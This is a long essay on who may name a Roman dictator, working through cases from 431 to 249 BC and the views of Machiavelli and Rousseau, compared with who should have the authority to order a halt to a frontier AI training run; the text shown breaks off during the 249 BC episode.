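# Who may halt a frontier AI training run: the Roman consul's sole power to name a dictator compared with modern halt authorities

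## How Rome named a dictator, and what halting a training run involves

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. It produces each model through a training run, a computation that uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A halt order is a binding instruction to stop work on a model because someone has concluded that it is dangerous. The order may cover training, use of the model inside the company, or release to the public. Laws, bills, company policies and treaty proposals place this power with very different people, and they vary on whether one person's decision should be enough.

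Under single-point authorisation, one person's decision is enough. Joint authorisation requires two or more people or bodies to agree before anything happens. This can lead to a missed halt, where a run that ought to stop carries on because someone who must agree is asleep, unconvinced or paid by results. If one person can act alone, the risk is a false halt, where that person's panic or bad information stops a run that was safe to continue.

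The Roman Republic elected two consuls each year as its chief magistrates. They had equal power, and van den Berge notes in *Roman Dictatorship* that each could veto the other's decisions. In an emergency, however, either consul could name a dictator without the other's consent. The dictator was a magistrate who had authority over the consuls until he finished one stated task.

Rome is a useful test because it was so wary of one-man power that it paired its highest offices and let each holder block the other, yet it still let one consul alone name a dictator. Devereaux, in *The Roman Dictatorship*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, so the rule had to work when consuls agreed, when they quarrelled and when no messenger could reach them. Modern halt rules do not descend from the Roman one, and a dictator usually had an army to command, while a halt order only makes something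 stop. The comparison is useful for the narrower question of who has to agree.

### From the senate's advice to the dictator's resignation

Rome had no written constitution, so historians infer the rules of the dictatorship from what magistrates did in the known cases. They can therefore describe most of the steps only as what usually happened.

The senate, a council made up mostly of men who had held office, usually began the process by passing a resolution that advised one or both consuls to name a dictator. The advice did not bind the consuls, though they almost never ignored it, and it could be specific enough to identify one man. In 216 BC Hannibal's army killed so many senators at the battle of Cannae that the survivors wanted a dictator to fill the empty seats. They asked for the oldest living ex-censor, who was Marcus Fabius Buteo. The senate had now settled the need, the task and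 the man, but it still left the appointment to a consul. Tarwacka (2013), in *‘Dictator senatui legendo’. The Unusual Dictatorship of M. Fabius Buteo*, quotes the Roman historian Livy, who says the senate called the consul Gaius Terentius back from his army in Apulia, in southern Italy, to name the dictator.

One consul then chose the dictator. If one was away, the other chose. If both were present and disagreed, they might draw lots, as they did in 431 BC. The dictator was generally a former consul, although Devereaux finds no formal requirement for this.

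To name a dictator, the consul rose at night, took the auspices (looked for signs of the gods' approval) and spoke the name. Bellomo (2018), in *La (pro)dittatura di Quinto Fabio Massimo (217 a.C.)*, gives the formula as rising, by night, in silence. Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), describes a consul doing this at midnight in 310 BC, "according to the traditional usage". Nobody is sure why it was done this way. Mark Wilson, in a long 2021 study of the office, suggests that the ceremony set the dictator apart from ordinary magistrates, though his reviewer in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, in *Dictator* (2022), says only "maybe".

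The ceremony was quick. Terentius named Buteo dictator on the night after he got back to Rome. *A New Perspective on the Early Roman Dictatorship, 501-300 B.C.* (Easton, 2010) quotes the historian Andrew Lintott, who describes an office that the Romans could fill with "the minimum of delay, since the man was simply nominated, not elected".

The curiate assembly, Rome's oldest voting body, might then vote on a law giving the dictator imperium, the power to command armies and hold courts. Devereaux knows of no dictator whom the assembly turned down and thinks the step may have been optional. The vote could still cause delay. In 310 BC the new dictator, Lucius Papirius, was putting the law to the assembly when the group due to vote first turned out to be one that had also voted first in the years of two famous disasters. He took this as a bad omen and adjourned.

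Every dictator had a mandate, the stated task for which the consul had named him. The most common, "for the business to be done", meant a war. Others covered holding elections while both consuls were on campaign, putting down sedition, or performing a religious rite. Scholars disagree about how far the mandate limited his power. Devereaux thinks that a dictator's near-total power did not necessarily extend beyond the mandate, and cites Manius Valerius, who was named dictator for a military crisis in 494 BC, told the senate that he could not use the office to settle the quarrel at home, and resigned. Tarwacka argues that the task never formally limited a dictator's power, and that the nomination expressed confidence that he would keep to it anyway. The evidence does not settle the matter, perhaps because a dictator who kept to his mandate would fit either theory.

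The dictator then gave up the office, generally early. Cincinnatus, the most famous example, left after fifteen days in 458 BC. Textbooks also give a limit of six months, which Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century historian who did most to systematise Roman public law, treated as absolute. Van den Berge doubts that any such limit applied. Drawing on the legal historian Marc de Wilde, he notes that six of the 94 recorded dictators stayed well beyond six months and that no surviving source mentions any controversy over this. Wilson's reviewer thinks that a limit may have applied to the first dictators and then fallen out of use once they had set the example of leaving when the work was done.

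Buteo's case is some evidence for the other side. In Livy's version, Terentius names him dictator for six months, and Buteo objects that a dictator with no war to fight should not have power for so long. This suggests that someone, perhaps Livy rather than Buteo, thought of six months as a general's normal term. Buteo enrolled 177 new senators and resigned immediately.

According to Devereaux, dictators left office quickly because the term was short anyway and a man won more credit by leaving conspicuously early than by staying on. Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, holds that the office lasted as long as the need did. The dictator himself usually decided when the need had passed.

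### What a consul could do without his colleague

The phrase "without consultation" needs some care. It means that the consul did not need his colleague's consent. The clearest case comes from 408 BC, when Rome had three consular tribunes, magistrates sometimes elected in place of consuls. The senate wanted a dictator for a war against the Volsci, a neighbouring people. Two of the tribunes objected at length that they were competent to run the war themselves. The third, Servilius Ahala, replied that if the senate held to its view he would name a dictator the next night, and he did so despite his colleagues' objections.

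Livy admires Ahala for this, but his own narrative partly supports the two colleagues who objected. The enemy lost "in a single easily-won battle", and the dictator came home with more success than glory, so the colleagues may well have been right that they could manage without a dictator. They resented the appointment, and Livy believes this is why they refused to hold consular elections afterwards.

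The power to name a dictator also worked as a threat. In a later quarrel in *Ab urbe condita*, Ahala, in office again, warns colleagues who are defying the senate that he will name a dictator at once to make them resign. The threat had force because he could act without their consent.

Ahala did not act against the senate either time. Historians have long disagreed about whether he could have. The traditional handbook view, which Brewminate's *A History of Dictatorship in the Ancient Roman Republic* repeats, is that a consul had no power to name a dictator until the senate had passed a decree. Wilson and another historian of the office, Frederik Vervaet, hold that a decree was customary but not strictly necessary. Bellomo writes that the consul "usually" had the senate's prior assent, which is compatible with their view.

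Ahala said in his speech that if anyone vetoed the formal decree, he would be content to act on the senate's bare resolution. In Livy's account, then, a nomination could go ahead without a valid decree, though Ahala made sure he had the senators' support. This is a single, doubtful case, and Wilson's reviewer remarks that the sources seldom report how much weight the senate, the people or the consul's own judgment carried, so both sides are arguing largely without direct evidence. The later view seems better, if only because a custom that magistrates nearly always followed would look like a law to someone compiling a handbook. In practice, a colleague could not stop a consul's nomination by refusing consent, but consuls rarely named a dictator unprompted.

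By custom, the consul also had to name someone other than himself. If he wanted to be dictator, he needed his colleague to name him. Declaring the emergency and running it were therefore separate jobs, and the man who declared it acquired a superior, which gave him a good reason not to declare one lightly. The separation was not complete. A dictator normally had a deputy, the master of the horse, and the man who named the dictator could receive that post, as Ahala did in 408 BC.

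### How far to trust the stories

Livy lived from 59 BC to AD 17, about four centuries after Ahala. Van den Berge stresses that Livy wrote to supply examples of good and bad character, and the Ahala episode fits that purpose suspiciously well, since Livy remarks that Ahala "furnished an example to his colleagues". Livy probably composed the speech himself. He also admits, in the passage that Easton translates, that the sources disagree on who the first dictator was.

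Later events also influenced accounts of the dictatorship. Díaz Fernández points out that most surviving accounts are very late, and that their writers understood the office in light of Sulla and Caesar, the first-century BC generals who revived the title and used it to remake or rule the state. Easton goes further and argues that early dictators had no more power than consuls and served as additional commanders. If Easton is right, the phrase "authority above the consuls" describes Sulla's dictatorship and was wrongly applied to earlier ones.

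Van den Berge reports that recent scholars find more fact in Livy than their predecessors did, and Bellomo regards the nomination procedure as regularly attested for the fourth and third centuries BC. Both views weigh against wholesale doubt. Varro, a scholar of the first century BC, derived "dictator" from *dicere*, to name, because a consul named the dictator. This derivation is doubtful, and Easton prefers "the one who gives orders", but Varro's explanation suggests that educated Romans thought of appointment by one man as the defining oddity of the office.

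The uncertainty matters less for a study of how rules are designed than it would for a biography of Ahala. Even an invented story about a magistrate overriding his colleagues is evidence of how Romans expected the rule to work. Such stories do not, however, provide a reliable rate of success.

### Stopping a training run

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as writing programs, and the software reinforces the attempts that score well. The usual measure of a run's size is compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

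Ending a training run is technically easy. An engineer with the right permissions can cancel the job with a command, and the chips stop soon after. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the bookkeeping it needs to carry on, such as its place in the data. To resume, engineers load the latest checkpoint, losing only what the chips had computed since. They do this often because hardware fails. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, in 54 days of a single run on up to about 16,000 chips. A halt of a few hours is therefore technically ordinary, but few people have the authority to order one.

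The cost of a halt depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a run uses 16,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour. Leaving them idle costs 16,000 × $2 × 24, or $768,000 a day, and about $23 million over thirty days. A developer can recover some of this by giving the chips other work, but if that work is training a close copy of the same model, the halt has achieved nothing. Over months, the delay may well harm the developer more than the idle hardware does, since competitors carry on and the unfinished model becomes outdated. A false halt corrected by the next morning therefore does far less harm than one that lasts into the next quarter, and a rule that treats them alike will probably be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

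A halted run also leaves checkpoints behind, and one from late in the run is already a working model or close to one. Staff can use it, thieves can copy it, and engineers can train it further and call the result a new run. Whoever drafts the halt order has to decide whether the company may keep its checkpoints and who may open them (safety testers have a good reason to). The drafter could also require the company to delete them, but then nobody could undo the halt without paying for the run again.

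Halting training also does not stop a company from using the model. Staff may use a model long before its public release, for instance as an agent that writes the company's code, and those copies can keep running after training stops. An order that covers only training would leave a dangerous model in use inside the company, as capable as before. Ending internal use requires shutting down those copies and withdrawing staff access.

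A ban on public release is narrower. It keeps the model from customers but allows training and internal use to continue, so it offers little protection against a model that causes harm before release. Timing also matters most for this order. Before launch, the company only has to wait. After launch, it can shut off a model that customers reach through its servers, but if it has published the parameters for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

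A consul's nomination of a dictator and an order to halt a training run can be compared on three questions. The first is who may trigger the measure: one person, any one of several, or only several together. The second is who may review it, and whether it stays in force during the review. The third is who may end it. Rome mostly left that decision to the dictator himself. The person who can lift a halt order may be the one who gave it, a different official, or the company that wants to use its chips again.

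## Consuls who refused, hesitated or could not be reached: 431, 310, 217 and 210 BC

A consul could name a dictator without his colleague's consent, but this power did not oblige him to name one. If one consul refused or was out of reach, the senate could still turn to the other, as it did successfully in 310 and 210 BC. In 431 and 217 BC neither consul would or could act, and Rome got its commander by illegal or untried methods.

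### 431 BC: both consuls refuse

In 431 BC the Aequi and the Volsci, two neighbouring peoples, had armies in the field, and the senate wanted a dictator. The consuls, Titus Quinctius and Gnaeus Julius Mento, quarrelled so persistently that, according to Livy, their obstinacy alarmed people more than anything else. They agreed only that there should be no dictator. Some of Livy's sources add that the senate wanted a dictator because the two had already lost a battle at Algidus, in the hills southeast of Rome. If so, the consuls had their reputations to protect as well as their rank, because the appointment would have looked like a public judgment on their generalship.

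Either consul could name a dictator without the other, but this made no difference. Having two consuls protected Rome against one man's grudge or bad judgment, but both had a reason not to name a dictator, because any consul stood to lose authority to him.

Quintus Servilius Priscus, a senior senator, then appealed to the tribunes of the plebs, who were different officials from the consular tribunes of 408 BC. The plebeians, the citizens outside Rome's old noble families, elected them as protectors, and a tribune could block a magistrate's act. Servilius instead asked them to make the consuls act. The tribunes saw a chance to increase their own authority. They withdrew to deliberate, then jointly announced that the consuls would obey the senate or go to prison.

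The consuls gave way, complaining that the senate had subjected the highest office in the state to the tribunes' power. They still could not agree which of them should name the dictator, so they drew lots. Quinctius won and named his own father-in-law, Aulus Postumius Tubertus.

In a note to this passage of Livy, the translator, Canon Roberts, calls the tribunes' threat illegal, because until then they could only obstruct a consul or protect people who disobeyed him. He thinks it worked because both plebeians and senators supported it. If the city had been divided, the consuls might well have ignored the threat. The tribunes could force the consuls to name a dictator but had no say in whom they chose, and Quinctius named a relative, Postumius. Postumius was a stern and capable commander who won the war, so the family tie did no harm in this case.

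### 310 BC: the only consul within reach hates the candidate

In 310 BC the consul Gaius Marcius was in trouble in Samnium, a mountainous region of southern Italy. The senate wanted Lucius Papirius, widely thought the best soldier of his day, as dictator. It doubted that a messenger could cross the hostile country around Marcius's army, and was not sure Marcius was still alive. That left the other consul, Quintus Fabius, who was campaigning in Etruria, north of Rome, to name the dictator.

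Fabius had good reason to refuse. As dictator in the 320s, Papirius had tried to have him executed for fighting a battle against orders. The senate could not compel Fabius to forget this, so it sent former consuls, men of his own rank, who could add their personal influence to the official resolution. In Livy's account, they handed him the document and made their case while he stared at the ground. He then walked out without a word, leaving them unsure what he would do. He named Papirius at midnight. When the envoys thanked him for his self-command, he said nothing and sent them away.

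In this case the second consul served as a backup, since Fabius could still name a dictator while Marcius was cut off. But Fabius was now the only man who could, and the outcome depended on whether he would put his duty above a personal hatred. The senate had set no date after which it could treat his silence as a refusal, and it had nobody to ask next. The envoys could appeal to his sense of duty and his standing among his peers, which was enough to persuade Fabius but might not have persuaded another man.

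Family pride may have shaped much of this scene. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, a website on the region's ancient history, quotes Livy's complaint that noble families had corrupted the records with funeral eulogies and lying inscriptions. The site suggests that writers who favoured the Fabii stressed Fabius's inner struggle to answer others who glorified Papirius. The classicist Stephen Oakley, whom the site also quotes, thinks much of the later Etruscan fighting in that year's narrative is probably fiction, though he would not reject Papirius's command outright. Nobody could have checked details such as the lowered eyes and the silence three centuries later. It is easier to believe that one consul was out of reach and the senate had to ask the other.

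### 217 BC: one consul dead, the other beyond Hannibal's army

In 217 BC Hannibal, the Carthaginian general who had invaded Italy, trapped a Roman army between the hills and Lake Trasimene. According to *Livy's History of Rome* (1905 translation), Hannibal's troops killed the consul Gaius Flaminius and 15,000 of his men. For several days the praetors, the magistrates who ranked below the consuls, kept the senate in session from sunrise to sunset. Before the senate had settled on a plan, it learned that Hannibal had also captured 4,000 cavalry whom the surviving consul, Gnaeus Servilius, had sent to help Flaminius.

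Only Servilius could now name a dictator. He was in the north, and Hannibal's forces made it hard to get a messenger or a letter through to him. Bellomo stresses that people in Rome knew he was alive. In principle they could have waited, as the senate had waited for Fabius in 310 BC, but this time they feared for the city itself. Having two consuls guarded against unrelated mishaps, such as one falling ill while the other held a grudge, but in 217 BC the same enemy had killed one consul and closed the roads to the other.

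The people therefore elected Quintus Fabius Maximus, a descendant of the consul of 310 BC. They also elected his master of the horse, Marcus Minucius Rufus, although a dictator normally chose his own deputy. No assembly had done this before.

Ancient writers disagreed about whether the vote made Fabius a dictator. In the Latin text that Bellomo prints, Livy first writes that the people "created" him dictator, but takes this back at the end of his account of the year. He admits that nearly all earlier historians gave Fabius the title, and that Coelius called him the first dictator appointed by the people. But only a consul could name a dictator, so Livy concludes that Fabius acted in place of a dictator (*pro dictatore*) and that his descendants later exaggerated the inscription on his bust. The Greek biographer Plutarch, in *Life of Fabius Maximus*, simply calls him dictator and says he chose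 Minucius himself.

Fabius also appears as dictator in an official list of magistrates from the time of the emperor Augustus, with a note that Key to Umbria translates as "because of an interregnum". An interregnum was a gap between consuls, when senators took turns as interrex, a temporary magistrate who arranged elections. Some modern historians infer that an interrex appointed Fabius dictator. Bellomo answers that Rome could not properly have an interregnum while a consul was alive, and that notes of this form always describe a dictator's task. Fabius's task may have been to hold an election to replace Flaminius.

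Other historians believe that a praetor appointed Fabius dictator under a special law, or that Servilius named him later, once a message could get through. A wait for Servilius would explain why Fabius did not march at once, but Bellomo thinks the delay can be explained without it. Fabius had to perform religious rites and raise two legions, and he did not want to march until Hannibal had moved away from Umbria, where the Carthaginians could have attacked his army and Servilius's separately.

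Bellomo concludes that the people simply elected Fabius, with a praetor presiding. For this to be valid, the Romans had to accept two legal fictions: that an election was equivalent to the naming ceremony, and that a praetor could preside over the choice of a magistrate superior to himself. Much of Bellomo's case depends on Livy's choice of verbs, which is weak evidence because Livy wrote two centuries later. The rival theories also depend on inference, but Bellomo's has the advantage of matching most of the ancient accounts.

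The improvised election gave Rome a commander, Fabius, but he soon lost full control of the army. His strategy of avoiding battle and wearing Hannibal down made Fabius deeply unpopular. A tribune, Marcus Metilius, accused him of dragging out the war to keep his power and proposed giving Minucius equal authority. The people agreed. Minucius suggested that they command on alternate days, but Fabius divided the legions instead. Hannibal then hid 5,000 men in the hollows of an apparently open valley and lured Minucius into attacking. Fabius arrived in time to save him, and Minucius gave back his half of the army.

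Bellomo thinks the irregular election probably made this opposition possible. Livy attributes the opposition to Fabius's strategy, which is enough to explain the anger. But the way the two men were elected may also have mattered, because the assembly had chosen both and could easily see Minucius as more than Fabius's subordinate.

### 210 BC: a consul rejects the senate's terms

Seven years later Rome was still at war with Hannibal, but this time it needed a dictator to hold elections. Without them the new year would begin with no consuls. Marcus Claudius Marcellus, one of the consuls of 210 BC, was pursuing Hannibal in southern Italy and wrote that it would be against the public interest to break off the pursuit. So the senate recalled his colleague, Marcus Valerius Laevinus, from Sicily. Reports then arrived that Carthage was hiring troops in Africa and fitting out a huge fleet to retake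 the island. The senate wanted Laevinus to name a dictator for the elections and return to Sicily at once.

Laevinus was willing to name a dictator. According to Livy's *The History of Rome*, he proposed Marcus Valerius Messalla, his fleet commander and a member of the same clan, and intended to name him after reaching Sicily. The senators replied that nobody outside Italy could become dictator. They also passed a decree requiring Laevinus to ask the people whom they wanted before he left Rome, and then to name that man. If he refused to ask them, a praetor was to do it, and if the praetor refused, the tribunes were.

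Laevinus refused, saying that the choice belonged to the consul. He had a fair case. The senate had suggested names before, but Plutarch, quoted by Bellomo, says that ordinarily neither the people nor the senate chose the dictator, and the magistrate named whomever he thought best. Laevinus also forbade the praetor to put the question to the people. The tribunes went ahead, and the day before the assembly met, Laevinus slipped away to Sicily by night. The people chose Quintus Fulvius, who was then at Capua, south of Rome.

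Fulvius was not yet dictator, because no consul had named him. The senate wrote to Marcellus, asking him to help the state that his colleague Laevinus had deserted, and Marcellus named Fulvius. Bellomo thinks he did so by letter. Laevinus's departure from the city did not cancel Marcellus's power to name a dictator, and Marcellus did not share Laevinus's motives. He had no candidate of his own, and a dictator who only held elections would take nothing from him. The appointment also let him stay with his army. In 431 BC, by contrast, both consuls had the same thing to lose.

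The senate's list of substitutes was of limited use. A praetor added little because he ranked below a consul, so Laevinus could simply order him not to act. The tribunes were outside the consul's command and could go ahead, but the whole list concerned only the vote. The decree provided no alternative to Laevinus for the naming itself, so the senate had to turn to the other consul, Marcellus. According to Bellomo, it did not repeat the improvised election of 217 BC because both consuls were alive and Rome could easily communicate with Marcellus.

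Plutarch, in *Life of Marcellus*, tells much the same story, and says that Laevinus left because he did not want others to dictate his choice. The preceding chapter, in Lexundria's *Life of Marcellus*, has the senate telling him to name Fulvius as soon as he got back from Sicily. In this version the senate had chosen Fulvius from the start, and the people's vote confirmed that choice. If Plutarch is right, Laevinus looks less like a deserter than an official defending his discretion. Having a second consul who could name a dictator rescued the procedure, but it also let the senate bypass a consul who had a respectable legal objection.

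Fulvius presided over the elections, and the first group to vote chose him as consul. Two tribunes protested that a man running an election should not accept votes for himself. Both sides agreed to let the senate decide. It wanted experienced generals in wartime, and Fulvius won the consulship.

### Machiavelli on why consuls held the power

Niccolò Machiavelli argues that the Romans let the consuls name a dictator because the consuls had the most to lose from the appointment. He makes this argument in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of the *Discourses* that he wrote in Florence between 1514 and 1519. A republic needs an emergency office, he says, because hardly any magistrate can act alone and several people take time to agree, which makes the usual procedures dangerous in a crisis. But creating a dictator shamed the consuls, who went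 from heading the city to taking orders. The Romans foresaw their resentment and let them make the appointment themselves, on the theory that injuries a man chooses to inflict on himself "hurt much less" than those he suffers from others.

An older translation, Standard Ebooks' *That the authority of the dictator did good and not harm*, makes clear that Machiavelli is making two predictions. Consuls who hold the power will act "willingly" when Rome needs a dictator, and they will feel less aggrieved afterwards. A consul might act willingly but feel no less aggrieved, or might fulfil neither prediction.

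The consuls of 431 BC had the power to name a dictator but refused to use it until they were threatened with prison, and they gave in bitterly. Livy remarks that they preferred defeat by the tribunes to defeat by the senate. If self-inflicted losses hurt less, as Machiavelli argues, they should have named a dictator on the senate's advice, before the threat. They seem to have felt the opposite, perhaps because coercion spared them from conceding that the senate had been right. Machiavelli could reply that giving in to the senate was not a free choice either, so they were only choosing between two defeats. He might also point out that the consuls drew lots to decide who would name the dictator. Livy does not explain why they could not agree, but if each wanted to do it, they still valued the right to choose. The consul who won the lot named his father-in-law, whom he may have preferred as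 a superior.

Laevinus's behaviour in 210 BC fits Machiavelli's theory better. He did not object to a dictator and refused only after the senate had taken the choice away from him, which suggests that control over the appointment did make it easier to accept. But a dictator who held elections in Rome would not have interfered with his command in Sicily, so he had little humiliation to soften. He wanted to keep the right to choose the man. On Machiavelli's theory, Marcellus should have been more resentful than Laevinus because he had no choice of candidate, yet he named Fulvius without any recorded complaint. A simpler explanation is that he lost nothing by the appointment.

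Machiavelli himself explains the events of 310 BC differently. In the chapter that Standard Ebooks titles *That love of his country should lead a good citizen to forget*, he attributes Fabius's decision to patriotism and observes that Fabius made his distaste plain. Fabius evidently still found it painful to name Papirius, even though he did so himself. He acted from duty, which should have been less necessary under the theory.

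Machiavelli also gives no evidence that the Romans reasoned this way. Another explanation is that consuls held the power to name a dictator because they had the authority he needed, whatever they felt about naming one. Bellomo describes the naming ceremony as the act by which a consul conferred that authority, above all the right to consult the gods on the state's behalf. This better explains the letter to Marcellus, since the senate still needed a consul to name Fulvius even though the people had already chosen him and nobody was trying to spare Marcellus's feelings.

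The argument about resentment is therefore at best partial. Letting a consul choose his own superior may have made him somewhat more willing to have one, but Rome could not rely on this when he thought he had too much to lose. Machiavelli seems to have seen this. Later in the *Discourses*, he returned to the quarrel of 431 BC and drew a firmer rule from it (Standard Ebooks, *That neither any council nor any magistrate should have power*). Where public business depends on one council or magistrate, the law must either oblige them to do it or provide that someone else "may and shall" do it if they fail. He thought Rome had escaped disaster only because the tribunes could overcome the consuls' obstinacy.

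Machiavelli's praise for the tribunes is hard to reconcile with his earlier chapter, where he warns that breaking the rules for a good purpose sets an example others will follow for a bad one, and that a sound republic provides a lawful remedy for every emergency. If Canon Roberts is right that the tribunes acted illegally, they did what Machiavelli warns against, however useful the result. They served as a backup in practice, but Rome had not given them that job in advance.

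Machiavelli's other example is a remedy written into law. In Venice the great council, which filled the public offices, sometimes refused out of ill humour to appoint successors, leaving the city and its subject territories without lawful governors. Some of the wiser citizens then passed a law that kept every official in post until the council had filled his place. The council could still refuse to appoint anyone, but it could no longer halt the government by refusing. A rule like this works where carrying on as before is safe. In Rome in 431 BC, that meant having no dictator, which was what the consuls wanted.

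## Nominations that were contested, annulled or bypassed: 339, 327, 249, 82 and 49 BC

The Venetian law dealt with officials who would not act. Rome also had consuls who acted promptly but named someone the senate did not want. In 339 BC the senate had to accept the consul's choice. In 327 BC priests found a religious flaw in the nomination, and in 249 BC the new dictator was an embarrassment and had to resign. In 82 and 49 BC the men who wanted the title had armies, and they obtained it without being nominated by a consul.

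### 339 BC: a consul names his own colleague

The consuls of 339 BC, Titus Aemilius Mamercinus and Quintus Publilius Philo, were fighting the Latins, Rome's neighbours and former allies. Publilius won a battle, and the senate voted him a triumph, a victory procession that was a general's highest honour. Aemilius was besieging the town of Pedum. According to Livy, when he heard the news he abandoned the siege and went home to demand his own triumph, though he had not yet won anything. The senate refused to grant one until Pedum fell. Aemilius spent the rest of his year in office publicly denouncing the senators, and he had grounds for complaint because plebeians had received a poor share of the conquered land.

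The senate then ordered the consuls to name a dictator. The stated task was the Latin war, but Livy says the senators wanted to restrict the consuls' authority. The two consuls took turns holding the fasces, the bundles of rods that symbolised their power. It was Aemilius's turn, and he named Publilius. Custom stopped a consul from naming himself but not his ally, and both men ended up more powerful than before.

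Publilius was a plebeian, and as dictator he carried three laws against the patricians, the old noble families. The first made the decisions of the plebeians binding on all citizens. The second required patricians to approve a bill before the main assembly voted on it, so they could no longer block it after the vote. The third reserved one of the two censorships for a plebeian. Other ancient writers credit the first law to a dictator of about 287 BC, so Livy may exaggerate what Publilius achieved.

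Whether this was an abuse depends on who is judging. Devereaux, in *Collections*, points out that a dictator needed an assembly's vote to make law, so Publilius must have had the voters' support. The patricians complained that he and the consuls had done more harm at home than good in the field. He had certainly gone beyond the war for which Aemilius had named him. Wilson, as his reviewer in *Dictator* explains, counts legislation as a second mandate that Romans sometimes asked a dictator to take on, but in Livy's account the senate had not asked Publilius to legislate.

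The senate erred by directing an emergency measure against the man who had to invoke it. Single-point authorisation works badly when the person with the power is also the problem, and the senate could not bypass him because his colleague was on his side. Nobody found a flaw in the nomination, and Publilius's laws remained in force after he left office.

### 327 BC: a flaw that nobody had witnessed

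Twelve years later Publilius was consul again, camped near Naples and expecting to capture the neighbouring town of Palaeopolis any day. His colleague, Cornelius, had taken an army into Samnium. Someone had to hold the elections, but Livy says recalling Publilius would have been most inexpedient. The tribunes therefore arranged a popular vote that let him continue as proconsul, a commander who kept a consul's powers after his year had ended. Cornelius's command was also extended, and he received written instructions to name a dictator for the elections. He named Marcus Claudius Marcellus, a plebeian.

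Marcellus never held the elections. Someone Livy does not name doubted that Cornelius had observed the proper formalities. The question went to the augurs, the priests who judged whether a public act had been carried out with valid religious signs, and they replied that Cornelius had not observed them. Livy does not report what he was supposed to have done wrong.

The tribunes called the ruling dishonest. They said the consul had risen at midnight and told nobody about the matter, officially or privately, and that nobody claimed to have seen or heard anything that would spoil the signs. They argued that the augurs, "sitting quietly in Rome", could not have known what had happened to a consul in his camp. They concluded that the augurs obviously objected to the dictator because he was a plebeian.

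Cornelius must have told Rome whom he had named, so "the matter" on which he had been silent was presumably the ritual and any trouble with it. On this reading, the tribunes' argument was careful. People in Rome could learn of a flaw if the consul confessed it or a witness reported it, and the tribunes denied that either had happened.

Flaws did come to light in both ways. Plutarch writes that Tiberius Gracchus, consul in 163 BC, discovered that he had made a mistake in the ritual for electing his successors and reported it himself. The senate wrote to the new consuls, who hurried back from their provinces and resigned. Plutarch also describes a dictator named Minucius who lost his post because someone heard a shrew-mouse squeak just as he was appointing his master of the horse. The squeak was a trivial reason to remove a commander, but other people present could confirm or deny that it had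 happened.

By the tribunes' own reasoning, nobody could know that Cornelius had done everything correctly either, so their argument did not show that the nomination was valid. He might have slept until dawn or ignored a bad sign and still sent Rome the same name. The Romans could check whom he had chosen but not how he had done it, because they had nothing like the records that can let an outsider check whether a company's chips have stopped. With no evidence on either side, the augurs' word was final, and they did not have to explain how they knew. They could therefore use their power to review nominations as a veto over any dictator they disliked, whether or not they did so in this case.

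The augurs had a motive to reject a plebeian dictator, since they were all patricians until a law of 300 BC opened their ranks to plebeians, and Publilius had recently shown what a plebeian could do with the office. But religious objections had also ended the dictatorships of two patricians in the 330s, Gaius Claudius Regillensis and Publius Cornelius Rufinus, and Livy says the augurs gave the ruling against Claudius. No one had raised such an objection to Publilius. These cases are too few to settle whether the augurs were biased, but they show that the augurs did not strike down every plebeian and spare every patrician. The tribunes' complaint about evidence is the stronger part of their case, since it holds whatever the augurs' motives were.

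Annulments also delayed the election of consuls. After Rufinus resigned, a pestilence broke out, and people suspected that the flaw in his nomination had tainted all the auspices. Rome went into an interregnum and needed five interreges before it had new consuls. The annulment of 327 BC led to a longer delay. The tribunes' protest failed, Rome again resorted to an interregnum, and in Livy's narrative only the fourteenth interrex managed to get consuls elected. Each interrex held office for five days, so this took more than two months. Marcellus's only task had been to hold those elections. He might have favoured candidates whom the patricians disliked, but it is hard to see how he could have delayed the elections as long.

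### Rousseau on naming a dictator in secret

Jean-Jacques Rousseau defended the dictatorship in a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762; Standard Ebooks, *The Dictatorship*). In a note, he remarks that the consul named the dictator secretly at night, "as if there were something shameful in setting a man above the laws".

There is little evidence that the Romans were ashamed, and Rousseau does not quite claim that they were. The ritual offers a plainer explanation. A stray noise could spoil the signs, as it did for Minucius, so a magistrate who wanted good ones had reason to look for them while everyone else was asleep. Roman magistrates took the auspices at night for ordinary business too. The darkness may also have kept objectors away, although no ancient writer says this was the purpose. The Romans kept only the act of naming the dictator secret, not his name. This secrecy did little to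 protect the state and, as the augurs' ruling on Marcellus showed, made even an honest nomination hard to defend.

Rousseau worried less about dictators abusing their power than about the Romans devaluing the office by using it for elections and ceremonies. He thought later Romans used it too little. His example is the conspiracy of 63 BC, when a bankrupt nobleman, Catiline, plotted to overthrow the government. The senate told the consuls to protect the state, and one of them, the orator Cicero, had several conspirators executed without trial. Cicero later went into exile for it. Rousseau argues that a dictator could have acted lawfully, and that Cicero did not propose one because he wanted the glory. In another note, Rousseau says that Cicero dared not name himself and could not be certain that his colleague would name him.

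If Rousseau is right, the custom that kept a consul from giving himself power also discouraged him from calling for a dictator at all. But Rousseau is guessing at Cicero's motives, and his guess is not needed to explain Cicero's reluctance. Sulla had made the title hateful less than twenty years earlier, which would have been enough to put off any consul.

### 249 BC: a dictator whom nobody wanted

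In 249 BC, during Rome's war with Carthage, the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher consulted the sacred chickens before a sea battle off Sicily. They refused to eat, which was a bad omen. He had them thrown into the water and, according to Suetonius's *The Life of Tiberius*, said that they might drink, since they would not eat. He then lost the battle. According to *Livy, Periochae 16-20*, an ancient summary of Livy's lost books, the senate recalled Pulcher and ordered him to appoint a dictator. He chose Claudius Glicia, "a man of the lowest kind".

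Suetonius identifies Glicia as Pulcher's messenger and treats the appointment as a second joke at the country's expense. Devereaux describes him as Pulcher's freedman, or former slave. Suolahti (1976), in *M. Claudius Glicia, qui scriba fuerat, dictator*, is more doubtful. The official list of magistrates records only that Glicia had been a scribe (a public clerk), and it gives his father's name in the form used for a citizen. Suolahti remarks that Suetonius and the summary would surely have mentioned slavery in the family if they had known of it, since it would have improved the story. Claudius was also a common name. The two men may have been patron and dependant, as the ancient writers imply, but no independent evidence connects them.

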